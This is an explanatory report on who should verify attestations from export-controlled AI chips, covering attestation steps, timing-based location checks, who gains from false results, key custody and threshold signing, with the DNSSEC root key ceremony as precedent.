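# Choosing who verifies evidence from governed AI chips: the chipmaker, a government, an international body or rival states together

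## What a governed chip reports and how the report is checked

AI chips are the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres, that companies use to train and run large AI models. The United States restricts their export. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues the licences, has to find out afterwards whether the chips stayed where they were licensed to go. This is hard because chips pass through server builders, distributors and resellers, and an inspector who reaches the data centre may see only what the owner wants seen. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the alleged scheme included non-working replica servers, with serial-number stickers, to show inspectors.

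An attestation is a signed report from a chip about itself, covering details such as its identity or the firmware (low-level software) it runs, that a distant party can check. Attestation is attractive because the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it, which is much harder to copy than a sticker. Researchers and legislators would like to use these reports to enforce export controls, and some would also use them to enforce domestic rules on AI development and agreements between states.

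The verifier checks attestations against a policy and says whether they pass. The relying party acts on the answer, for example by renewing a licence or opening an investigation. The inspected party is the company or state that has the chips. The choice of verifier matters because a verifier can lie, fail or spy, and with the right keys it can disable a chip. How much any verifier can learn depends on what the chip can report.

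### One attestation, step by step

At the factory, each chip generates or receives a device key, a secret it uses to sign its attestations. Anyone can check those signatures with the matching public key, but can't use it to make them. The manufacturer signs a certificate to confirm that the public key belongs to a genuine chip, and a chain of certificates connects it to a root key, whose holder decides which device keys count as genuine.

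*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) explains that what the factory must protect depends on where the device key is generated. If the factory generates the key and copies it into the chip, it must guard both the generator and the path from the generator to the chip. If the chip generates the key and never releases it, the factory only has to prevent anyone from submitting a false public key for certification.

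To check a chip in a distant data centre, a verifier sends it a nonce, a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted. The chip signs the nonce together with measurements of its firmware, which in practice are short digests that change if anyone alters the code. Because the nonce is new each time, the owner cannot alter the firmware and then resend a report from before the change. The nonce proves that the chip signed after the verifier asked, but the chip may have taken the measurements much earlier, when it started up.

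Code that the manufacturer has fixed in the chip measures the next program before starting it, that program measures the one after, and so on. Nothing measures the manufacturer's code itself, so any verifier has to accept it on the manufacturer's word.

When the reply arrives, the verifier confirms that it contains the right nonce and that the signature matches the chip's public key. It follows the certificates up to a root key it already has on file and checks whether the issuer has revoked any of those certificates. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a way to check for revocation in real time for the company's own chips. Then the verifier compares the measurements with the reference values, the list of known-good measurements for that hardware and firmware.

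The reference values also need protection, because a forged list of good values would help a cheat as much as a forged report. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the fields in an attestation result for the company's GPUs, therefore includes separate certificate checks for the chip's report, the driver's reference values, and the reference values for the card's start-up firmware.

Finally, the verifier signs a result and passes it on. NVIDIA's format gives an overall pass or fail, the chip's model, a unique identifier, the firmware versions, and whether debugging functions are on. It has no field for the chip's location or the work the chip is doing. A pass therefore means only that a genuine chip is running approved firmware. The firmware may still have an undiscovered flaw, and the owner may be using the chip for work the licence forbids.

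### The roles, and who fills them

Birkholz and colleagues wrote their description, RFC 9334, for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. RFC 9334 is an informational document, not a standard, but it names each job in the sequence.

| Role | Job | In an export case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed report | The AI chip |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester is genuine and guards its key | The chipmaker, through its certificates |
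| Reference value provider | Supplies the known-good measurements | The chipmaker, or perhaps a laboratory that has examined the firmware |
| Verifier | Checks the report and issues a result | The party to be chosen |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | BIS |

There is also a "verifier owner", which writes the rules that a report must satisfy. It can be a different body from the one that runs the servers.

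One organisation may fill several of these roles. NVIDIA certifies its own chips and, according to its *Architecture Overview*, publishes the reference values and runs a remote verification service and a revocation service. Customers can also run the verifier locally. Using another company's verification service may not remove the dependence on NVIDIA. Intel's service, for example, accepts reports from NVIDIA GPUs but forwards them to NVIDIA's service for the actual check, and it issues no result when NVIDIA's service is down.

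Birkholz and colleagues do not object to combining roles, but they ask designers to make sure that the security they assumed still holds without separation. They also observe that anyone who can alter the policy, the endorsements or the reference values can corrupt the whole process. A verifier that takes all three from the chipmaker is independent only in that it runs the check itself.

The result can reach the relying party by either of two routes. In the passport model, the inspected party sends the chip's report to the verifier, receives a signed result and presents it where needed. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the report and forwards it to the verifier. This second route can expose the raw report to the relying party, revealing which firmware a data centre runs and so which weaknesses an attacker might try. A company may not mind its own government having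 this information but would object to a rival state having it.

### The location check

Nothing described so far shows where a chip is. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), advises against relying on GPS alone, because a cheat can fake the signals with about $200 of equipment. Most proposals instead use a location check. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. The reply time gives an estimate of how far away the chip can be.

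The arithmetic is simple. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to travel out and back, so each millisecond of the round trip accounts for at most 100 km of separation. For a round trip of *r* milliseconds,

distance ≤ 100 × *r* km.

A reply after 10 ms puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark. A reply after 100 ms puts it within 10,000 km, a circle that covers about half the Earth's surface (Ye, Ryan and colleagues, 2026, *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts*).

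The check can prove that a chip is near the landmark, but not that it is far away. Congestion, a roundabout route or an owner who delays the reply will make a chip look farther away than it is. A regulator therefore cannot use a slow reply to show that a chip has gone to a forbidden country. It can only ask the owner to show that the chip is somewhere else. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia (Erich Grunewald's example in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*) and the nearest restricted territory is 1,500 km from the landmark. A signed reply in less than 15 ms shows that the chip is outside that territory, but a reply after 40 ms does not show whether it is inside or outside.

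*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that regulators could presume a violation whenever a chip's evidence doesn't rule one out. This is workable, but fair only to owners with a landmark nearby.

The distance a verifier infers from a signal's delay depends on the speed it assumes. Ordinary internet routes are indirect, and Ye and colleagues cite a finding that the effective signal speed was at most four ninths of the speed of light on all but 0.04% of measured paths. At that speed, a 10 ms round trip would place a chip within about 670 km, rather than the 1,000 km implied by two thirds of the speed of light. But an owner with a private, fairly straight fibre line can exceed the ordinary speed and make a chip look nearer than it is, which is one of the attacks O'Gara and colleagues describe. Assuming two thirds of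 the speed of light prevents this attack over fibre, but not over a radio or laser link through air or space, where signals move at nearly the full speed of light. If the owner could build such a link, the safe allowance is 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time.

With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap. Ye and colleagues tried this for twenty days in August 2026, using 42 servers in 29 countries to locate ordinary internet hosts rather than AI chips. When only three or four servers could time a host, the area where it could be had a median radius of 7,442 km. When twenty or more could, the median fell to 427 km. The servers were more useful for refuting claimed locations than for finding hosts. For 6,852 of 113,655 addresses, the timings ruled out the position listed in a commercial database.

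*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a smaller trial that timed a cloud GPU, accepted its true site and rejected nine of eleven false ones. The hosts that Ye and colleagues timed had no reason to fake their delays, whereas a smuggler would. Even so, the results suggest that a dense network of landmarks can often locate a chip to within a large country, and that an owner close to a restricted border will have trouble proving which side the chip is on.

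The timings reported by the landmarks must also be genuine. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an adversary who gains control of a landmark can falsify its timings without tampering with the network in between. The party that legitimately runs the landmark can do the same.

### Reporting and enforcing, today and on paper

Chips might one day report much more. O'Gara and colleagues describe signed counts of the computation in a training run, the hours a chip has been active, and the number of chips wired together in a cluster. These counts would let a regulator check what developers now only declare, such as whether a model's training passed 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk.

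A chip could also enforce a rule itself, instead of only reporting information for people to act on. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licensing scheme in which a regulator uses a licence key to sign a permission for a fixed amount of computing. The chip checks the signature, meters its own work, and stops or slows down when the allowance runs out. Each licence names one chip and has a higher number than the one before, so an owner cannot share or reuse it. *5G CATS* (2026) ties enforcement to location. A chip that misses a timed location check suspends its work until it passes the next one.

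A mistaken report leads to an awkward phone call or an inspection for the owner, but a mistaken refusal of a licence stops a data centre. The data centre also stops if the licensing server is down on the day the old licence expires.

Only part of this exists. Attestation of identity and firmware ships today. The location check is at an earlier stage. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report a rudimentary prototype on NVIDIA's H100 chips and a version that NVIDIA is developing, reportedly for its newer Blackwell chips first. Trustworthy counting of computation is less developed. H100s contain performance counters, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that their designers meant them for debugging, not for use against the chip's owner, and classes on-chip metering as a matter for further research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop metering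 and another four years before enough chips in use would have it. Expiring licences are still only a proposal for governing AI chips, though Intel On Demand does something similar commercially by selling customers the right to unlock functions of a processor.

### What no verifier can mend

Every check described here depends on the chip replying, so none works on a chip that is in a crate or warehouse, or in a data centre that its owner has cut off from outside networks. Avellar and Grunewald accept that timing would miss any diversion between export and installation. The verifier can notice a missing report only if it has a list of the chips that should be reporting, and it cannot tell from the list why a chip has stopped. Some chips stop because they break. In one study of 1,056 GPUs that Avellar and Grunewald cite, operators physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a fleet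 of 100,000 would lose about 450 chips a year without any smuggling. IAPS counts a chip that stops reporting as suspicious, which is reasonable as long as suspicion leads to a visit before any penalty.

Anyone who extracts a chip's device key can sign reports that pass the check, no matter who the verifier is. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, identifies this weakness in current location checks.

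## Who might cheat in each setting, and what a verifier must be able to do

The owner of a chip is the most obvious party to cheat, but others can also gain from a false result. The company that sold the chip wants to keep selling, the cloud company that rents it out wants to keep its customers, and the government that wrote the rule may have its own reasons to report a false violation or overlook a real one. Choosing a verifier therefore starts with listing the parties that could gain. A party on that list may still be the best choice, but someone else must then be able to check its work.

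A false result can either clear a violator (a false pass) or blame an innocent party (a false accusation). The two errors usually harm different people, who will therefore disagree about how strict the verifier should be.

### Export control

A buyer or reseller who diverts chips to a forbidden country needs a false pass from the verifier, and the Super Micro case suggests how much that can be worth. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers as if for its own use, repackaged them and sent them on to China. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reports alleged sales of $2.5 billion and diverted servers worth more than $510 million. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers this case and four other US prosecutions over NVIDIA equipment. Relabelled goods and legitimate-looking companies recur across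 the five cases.

The seller's position is less clear. It has already made the sale when the diversion happens, so a check that uncovers the diversion can only lose it a customer. It can profit from a fraud without joining it, as long as it doesn't investigate closely. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or NVIDIA, and Super Micro says the accused men broke its policies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026). However, Super Micro pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting hardware to Iran, as Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal* recounts.

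Even if a company wants accurate checks, some of its staff may try to cheat. Taiwan has indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal server exports. They include a senior manager at NVIDIA, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). The allegations are unproven, but they suggest that a seller who runs the checks would have to prevent its own sales staff from interfering with them.

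Chipmakers also have reasons to want accurate checks. NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware that diversion is "a losing proposition across the board", because it gives no service or support to diverted systems. O'Gara and colleagues say a chipmaker could use monitoring to catch customers who build AI clusters from cheaper gaming GPUs in breach of its terms. They also expect that governments confident in monitoring would have less need to extend export controls to more countries, which would leave the chipmaker with more customers. This last incentive is weaker than it looks, because the chipmaker benefits if governments believe the monitoring works, even when it doesn't.

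If a verifier wrongly clears a buyer, this harms the exporting government most, because the chips reach the country it meant to keep them from, while the seller keeps the money. A false accusation harms the buyer, which may lose its licence and its supply, while the government that made the mistake suffers little at first. More buyers may soon face this risk, since EconoTimes reports that the US Commerce Department will require licences for shipments of advanced chips to five countries. If regulators presume a violation in doubtful cases, the buyer bears the harm from those cases instead of the government.

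### Domestic rules for AI developers

A developer has reason to cheat when a rule would delay a release or require expensive tests. O'Gara and colleagues warn that competition may push companies to release models without adequately assessing the risks. But a developer may be able to hide a large training run without falsifying anything. Ansari cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that the developer of BLOOM, a language model trained with 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could in theory have presented the run as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. If the developer spread those jobs over several cloud companies, each company could report truthfully on its own share, and a verifier that saw only one company's reports would miss the run.

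Ansari describes another way to get around a threshold. A developer trains a large model above it, never releases that model, and uses it to teach a smaller one that stays below. An attestation about the smaller model's training would then be accurate but would not serve the rule's purpose.

A cloud company risks losing a customer if it reports a violation, and if it breaks a rule itself, it may prefer to blame the customer. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest settling who is to blame by requiring cloud companies to report violations. A cloud company should notice a violation on its own machines before an outside verifier does, so its silence would count against it. This seems fair when one company hosts the whole run, but when a developer has split the run across several companies, each sees only an ordinary job and has nothing to report.

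Regulators can also have an interest in the result. O'Gara and colleagues plausibly expect government bodies to pursue safety with less commercial pressure than companies, but Ansari warns that large AI firms may capture the regulator. A captured regulator can keep good relations with the industry by giving a false pass, and it may be stricter with the large firms' smaller competitors. An overly curious regulator is tempted to raise false alarms, because suspicion gives it grounds to demand more records, which may contain trade secrets or personal data.

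A false pass harms the public and the developers who spent money on complying. A false accusation delays the accused developer's release, and if the regulator orders a data centre to stop, the order may interrupt other customers too.

### An agreement between rival states

Each state in such an agreement may both inspect and be inspected. An inspected state gains if it exceeds a limit while its rival stays within it. Baker and colleagues note that the state that complies may weaken its own AI industry and still face the hazards created by the other's systems.

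A state that inspects its rival can gain from making a false accusation, because it may want an excuse to leave the agreement or to look more closely at the rival's data centres. An honest state therefore has grounds for refusing some inspections. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that the location of military hardware can be a serious vulnerability. Baker and colleagues observe that a verifier could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That discourages a cheat from refusing, but it also penalises a state that has only military secrets to hide.

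The chipmaker might also cheat, because it has its headquarters in one of the two states, and that state's government could press it to build in a hidden function or to make chips used at home under-report their activity. The other state would struggle to detect this. As Harack and colleagues explain, nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, and chipmakers guard the designs and production methods that would make the job easier. A US inspector would have the same doubts about a chip from China's Huawei as a Chinese inspector would about one from NVIDIA.

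A false pass harms the state that complies. A false accusation hurts the accused state first, but both states lose if the agreement collapses. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to a serious violation, from sanctions to cyber or military attack, so a mistake here could have far worse consequences than a lost licence. For ambiguous evidence, they propose starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the computing cluster and partial penalties. Most honest misunderstandings should end at an early step, but a cheater can use each step to gain time.

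### Who gains from a false result

| Setting | Party | Gain from a false pass | Gain from a false accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Buyer or reseller | Profit from diverted chips | A competitor loses its supply |
| Export control | Chipmaker or server builder | Keeps the sale and the customer | Little |
| Export control | Exporting government | Avoids admitting that its controls leak | A reason to withhold chips |
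| Domestic rules | Developer | Avoids tests, delays or limits | A competitor's release stalls |
| Domestic rules | Cloud company | Keeps a large customer | Shifts blame for its own violation |
| Domestic rules | Regulator | Good relations with the industry | A reason to demand more data |
| Rival states | Inspected state | A secret lead over its rival | None |
| Rival states | Inspecting state | Keeps an agreement that its leaders want | An excuse to leave, or to look closer |
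| Rival states | Chipmaker based in one of them | Protects its home state or its sales | Helps its home state press the rival |

No verifier can avoid both errors completely. For a given quality of evidence, a stricter rule misses fewer violators but leads to more false accusations. Harack and colleagues note that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. They add that even if a flawless system covered 80% of a state's computing hardware, whether the other 20% matters would depend on the agreement's purpose. Someone has to make that judgement, and the table is a reason not to leave it to one party. In some cases there is no evidence to base it on. For example, Ansari found no published study of how often a system that looks for AI training in power consumption would raise a false alarm.

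### What published work leaves open

Most research on chip governance covers how to verify in much more detail than who should do it. Baker and colleagues explicitly set the second question aside. Their verifier can be a government body or a third party, and they cite nuclear precedents for both. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects on behalf of many states, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly. O'Gara and colleagues refer to "governments, external auditors or other relevant stakeholders" without choosing among them.

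Ansari comes closer by matching mechanisms to domestic rules, bilateral agreements, treaties and industry self-regulation. The model for treaties is the IAEA, and the model for domestic rules is the Financial Action Task Force, through which governments agree on common standards against money laundering and review each other's compliance. However, Ansari does not examine which parties would support or oppose each mechanism, and lists as an open question who the approvers should be when a training run needs approval from several parties.

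Even with well-engineered chips, it would still matter who the verifier is. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple propose chips that could prove how much computing a training run used, or that a model passed a safety test, without sending sensitive data to third parties. They want an open design that independent researchers can examine for backdoors, and public funding to develop it, because they doubt that industry has the incentives to build it alone. Such chips would reduce what a verifier can steal and what a chipmaker can hide, but someone would still have to decide which root keys and firmware to accept, and what to do when a chip stops reporting. Ammann and Dalrymple do not say who should make these decisions.

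### Four tests for a verifier

Each candidate has to answer four questions, and the answers should rest on evidence rather than reputation:

- Trust: what would this party gain by lying, and who would notice?
- Technical capacity: can it check without borrowing the inspected party's or the vendor's tools?
- Legitimacy: what law or consent gives it the role?
- Acceptability: will the inspected party install, connect and keep the mechanism?

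The table gives the likely gains, but who else sees the evidence matters just as much for trust. If only the chipmaker receives the chips' reports, it could wrongly pass a favoured customer for years. Doing so would be much riskier if a regulator received the same reports and could repeat the check.

A verifier must do more than run the verification software, because it can't catch a dishonest chipmaker if it relies on the chipmaker's inputs. Baker and colleagues suggest that parties who distrust the vendor may be able to revoke its keys and transfer the power to approve firmware to the verifier. The verifier would then need staff who can judge firmware. Baker and colleagues also point out that a rational cheat picks the route with the lowest chance of detection, so expertise in signatures is of little use unless someone also counts the chips.

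The capacity a verifier needs depends on who might cheat. Ansari expects commercial firms mainly to modify firmware or disguise their workloads. Well-funded groups could also disturb a chip's voltage at the right moment to make it accept an invalid licence. A state could open chips and edit their circuits, though it would struggle to do this to thousands of them. The more serious threat is that a state could plant a flaw in the design or at the factory, so that every chip in a production run carries it. A domestic regulator may need only good software and access to records, but a verifier between rival states must also examine the supply chain.

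A verifier can show that it is legitimate by pointing to a statute, licence condition, contract or treaty that names it and sets out what it may inspect. Consent can be enough, but the inspected party may be able to withdraw it. Ansari cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which evaluates models by agreement with their developers rather than under a statutory duty. The IAEA also depends on the consent of the states it inspects.

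A verifier with full legal authority can still fail if the owner finds its checks unacceptable, because the owner may disconnect the chips or buy different ones next time. Evidence of acceptability includes what the owner has accepted before, what the check would reveal, and what the owner gets in return. Acceptability also depends heavily on who controls the licences the chips need to keep working. Harack and colleagues explain that an inspected state that runs the licensing system can leave an agreement and keep its chips working. If the verifier runs the system, the state has more to lose by leaving, but the verifier can also stop the chips for reasons of its own.

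The tests often conflict. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the size of training runs, and someone has to check NVIDIA chips in a Chinese data centre. NVIDIA would have a large technical advantage, since it designed the chips, signs their firmware and holds the root key. But it is a US company, so China would have good reason to refuse it regular access to the data centre. A Chinese agency would be far more acceptable to China, but the United States would then be relying on the state it wants to check. Harack and colleagues describe the same conflict more generally, writing that verifiers prefer to check directly because they get more reliable information, while inspected parties prefer an intermediary that protects their secrets. A neutral agency might win the consent of both states, but if it had to borrow NVIDIA's reference values and software, China would still have to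 trust NVIDIA.

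## Dividing the work: rules, licences, keys and checking

Verification covers seven jobs, and a different party could do each. Dividing them would make the conflict over NVIDIA chips in a Chinese data centre easier to resolve than if one party had to do everything. NVIDIA might keep the jobs that need its knowledge of the chips and leave the rest to someone China accepts.

| Job | What the holder decides | Who does it for AI chips today |
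|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | What counts as a violation | Governments, such as BIS for US exports |
| Approving firmware | Which code the chips will run | The chipmaker |
| Vouching for device keys | Which chips are genuine | The chipmaker |
| Supplying reference values | Which measurements count as good | The chipmaker |
| Issuing operating licences | Whether a chip may run, and how fast | Nobody yet |
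| Checking attestations | Whether a report passes | The chipmaker's service, or a customer running the software itself |
| Punishing | What follows a failure | Governments and courts |

The chipmaker already does most of the technical work, although nobody chose it to govern chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) traces the encryption and verification features of recent GPUs to demand for better protection of models and data. Customers who buy these features want to know that a machine is safe to use. They have little reason to suspect the manufacturer of helping someone cheat, but a regulator may have one.

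Birkholz and colleagues separate the policy for judging a chip's report from the policy for acting on the result. Different bodies can write the two policies. For instance, a chipmaker might decide that firmware version 5 or later passes, while BIS decides that an owner loses its export licence after two failures in a month. The chipmaker could then protect its customers from BIS's penalty, however strict, by leaving a flawed version on the approved list.

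### What a dishonest key holder could do

Most of the technical jobs depend on control of a key, so asking who holds each key is a useful way to judge a proposal.

| Key | Honest use | What a dishonest holder could do | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device key | Signs one chip's reports | Imitate that chip from another machine | One |
| Root key | Certifies device keys as genuine | Forge chips that don't exist, or disown real ones | All chips under that root |
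| Firmware-signing key | Approves the code a chip will run | Alter chips' behaviour so that they under-report, leak data or stop | All that install the code |
| Licence key | Permits a chip to run | Shut chips down by withholding permission, or exempt a favoured owner | All that need a licence |
| Result-signing key | Signs the verifier's pass or fail | Invent a pass for a chip nobody checked, or a failure for an honest one | All that the verifier covers |

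The holder of the root key can forge a chip's identity without manufacturing anything. It can generate a key pair on a laptop, certify the public key as belonging to a GPU, and sign any report it likes. A smuggler with such a certificate could run the real chips in China and pass the location check by having a laptop in Malaysia respond in their place.

A regulator can limit this power by keeping its own list of chips. Birkholz and colleagues explain that a verifier may store the public keys of particular devices and trust only those, rather than everything the manufacturer vouches for. If BIS recorded each chip's public key before export, a thief who later stole the root key could not add new chips to the list. BIS would still depend on the chipmaker's honesty when it recorded the keys, and would have to maintain an entry for every chip.

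The firmware-signing key gives its holder more varied ways to cheat. Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Part II* of the same series that a chip with secure boot runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. A chip with rollback protection also refuses versions numbered below a stored minimum, so a thief can't reinstall an old version with a known flaw. But a dishonest signer could release a harmful version that raises the minimum, and owners who discovered the harm couldn't go back to an earlier version.

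Another party can catch this if it controls the list of reference values. New firmware produces new measurements, so a chip running it fails the check until someone adds those measurements to the list. A signer that keeps the list can add them itself, but if an independent laboratory keeps it, the signer has to get the harmful code past the laboratory's examiners.

The firmware-signing key can also become an off switch. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a "guarantee processor", an extra chip that monitors what goes in and out and can enforce rules. To keep these processors up to date, they suggest that each one could block its AI chip unless it regularly installs a firmware update, for example every three months. A signer that stopped issuing updates would then stop every such chip within three months. If an agreement gave the licence key to an international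 body but left firmware signing with the chipmaker, each would hold an off switch, and the negotiators might overlook the chipmaker's.

Designers can sometimes remove a dangerous power instead of dividing it. In Petrie and colleagues' proposal, tampering with the enclosure erases the chip's secret keys and optionally destroys the chip. The circuit that does this is separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

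If the relying party sees only results, a forger needs only the result-signing key. How much the relying party sees depends on the route the evidence takes.

### The passport and background-check routes

RFC 9334 names its two routes after passports and background checks. A passport office examines a citizen's birth certificate, and an immigration desk later accepts the passport without seeing the certificate. An employer running a background check takes an applicant's claims and verifies them directly with the school or former employer.

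An owner renewing an export licence by the passport route would attach the verifier's signed result to its application. The verifier sees the chips' reports, while BIS sees only the result. The owner can show the result to several parties without telling the verifier who they are. A stored result may still be usable when the verifier's servers are down.

In this arrangement, the owner sees the result first and can hide a failure. A data centre could fail at nine o'clock, restore approved firmware, pass at ten and submit only the second result. An expiry date on results limits how long an old pass remains useful but doesn't reveal the failure, so the verifier has to report failures directly to BIS. An owner with a choice of verifiers could also try several and submit the most favourable result, so BIS would have to name the verifier or require reports from all of them.

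In the background-check route, the reports go through BIS, so it learns of every failure and can choose when to ask. It can also send the same reports to another verifier and compare the answers.

This reduces the owner's privacy, because BIS may be able to read the reports it forwards. The owner could encrypt them so that only the verifier can open them, but BIS could then get a second opinion only if the owner had also encrypted a copy for the second verifier. Birkholz and colleagues also allow the owner to ask the verifier to prove its identity, and even to attest to its own software, before the owner sends anything sensitive.

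The two routes can be combined. Birkholz and colleagues describe a relying party that gets a result by background check and gives it to the owner to use elsewhere. BIS might do this for a company in Malaysia that must also satisfy the Malaysian government. The passport route would probably be easier to negotiate when the relying party is a foreign rival, but only if the verifier must report failures to both sides.

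### Is separation worth the trouble?

Separating the jobs forces a cheat to corrupt more than one party. It also makes the work easier to audit, because each handover between parties leaves a signed record. An auditor can compare the dates when the chipmaker signed a firmware version, when the laboratory approved its measurements, and when the first pass occurred. When one party does all three jobs, the auditor has only that party's internal records.

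But separating these roles causes delay. Suppose the chipmaker finds a serious flaw and issues a patch on Monday, but the laboratory needs until Friday to examine it. Owners who install the patch at once will fail their checks, while those who wait will pass with firmware that attackers know how to break. The regulator can allow a grace period for new versions, but owners could also use that period to cheat.

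When a chip fails verification after an update, it can also be unclear who is to blame. The chipmaker may blame the laboratory's outdated list, the laboratory may say the chipmaker sent the measurements late, and the verifier can truthfully say it applied the list it had. Meanwhile, the owner's licence may expire. One party should therefore be required to answer the owner by a deadline, even if another party caused the problem.

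More parties also mean more chances of a breakdown. Suppose a licence renewal requires live responses from five services, each available 99% of the time. If they fail independently, all five are available only 0.99⁵ = 95.1% of the time. Renewal is then impossible for a total of about 18 days a year, compared with fewer than four for a single service. Stored results and long renewal windows reduce the harm, but they also give a dishonest owner more time between checks.

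Separation is worth these drawbacks where one party would catch another's misconduct, as when different parties handle firmware and reference values, or checking and punishment. Elsewhere it may add little. For example, the chipmaker makes both the device keys and the chips that contain them, so having another organisation handle the certificate paperwork would not stop the chipmaker from getting a false key certified.

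### Threshold signing, with numbers

Several parties can also share one job. In threshold signing, a signature is valid only if a set number of key holders act together. Petrie and Aarne propose that chips accept an update only if enough stakeholders on a list fixed in advance approve it. Different kinds of update could need different approvals. For example, a security patch might need fewer signatures than a new limit on training.

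A chip can store every holder's public key and count the valid signatures it receives, which shows auditors who approved what. Alternatively, the holders can split one private key into shares, enough of which together produce an ordinary signature. This suits existing chips that can check only one signature, but auditors may need separate records to find out who took part.

Suppose that in a given year each holder has a 5% chance of falling under an attacker's control, independently of the others. A single holder fails 5% of the time. If any three of five holders can sign, the attacker needs at least three, and the probability is

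10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12%. The terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five holders are compromised.

Holders can also refuse to sign or be absent. The table uses an assumed 5% chance of this for each holder whenever the group needs a signature, again independent of the other holders.

| Signatures needed | Chance of forgery | Chance of a blocked signature |
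|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Two rivals would probably start with a 2-of-2 scheme, in which both must sign, because neither wants the other to sign alone. If each holder independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, an attacker compromises both 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. But either holder can block a signature. If each independently does so 5% of the time, at least one will block 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time, almost twice as often as a single holder would.

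The effect of a blocked signature depends on what the chips do without a signature. If they need a new signature to keep running, either state can stop the other's data centres by refusing to sign. If they run until both states sign an order to stop, a violator can keep its chips running by withholding its signature. Adding a neutral third key holder and letting any two of the three sign would cut the chance of a block to 0.725%. However, each rival would have to give up its veto, because the neutral holder could side with the other.

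All these figures assume that the holders fail independently, which is unrealistic when they answer to one government. A single court order, secret directive or change of minister can affect them all. The US key-escrow plan of the 1990s had this weakness because it split each key between two agencies of the same executive branch. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a government orders all five holders to sign something improper and they obey. The chance of forgery in the 3-of-5 group then rises from 0.12% to about 2.1%, and adding more holders under the same government cannot bring it below 2%.

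Rival states are less likely to conspire with each other, which makes the 0.25% figure more believable. But a diplomatic crisis would make both more likely to refuse at the same time, and that is when a disputed licence or a stop order would matter most. The 9.75% figure is therefore probably too low for a crisis, perhaps much too low.

### How the internet protects its root key

The closest working precedent is the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns internet names into numerical addresses. A security extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to the directory so that resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, can reject forged answers. Trust in those signatures depends on this one key, the Key Signing Key (KSK), which the non-profit ICANN manages through its Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) function.

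ICANN shares the work with Verisign, a US company that signs the root directory with separate working keys. A month or two before each ceremony, Verisign sends IANA the public keys it wants signed for the next calendar quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* explains that ceremonies usually take place four times a year and that each set of working keys serves for three months. Verisign therefore can't keep signing for long without IANA's approval, and someone who stole a working key would have only a limited time to use it.

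Staff from ICANN and Verisign attend the root key ceremony, along with external auditors, occasional guests and Trusted Community Representatives, who are volunteers from the wider internet community. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) assigns separate roles to the administrator who runs the ceremony, the person who controls the safe, and the internal and external witnesses. The root key stays in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign without revealing the key.

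Some of the volunteers are Cryptographic Officers, who help to activate the module and attest that the ceremony followed the rules. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* says each officer has the key to a safety deposit box in ICANN's facility, where the smart cards for the module are kept. The facilities on the east and west coasts of the United States each have their own set of officers. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* says IANA calls more than three officers to each ceremony in case flights are delayed, which implies that three are enough. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists past officers from several countries, including Brazil, Nepal and the United States.

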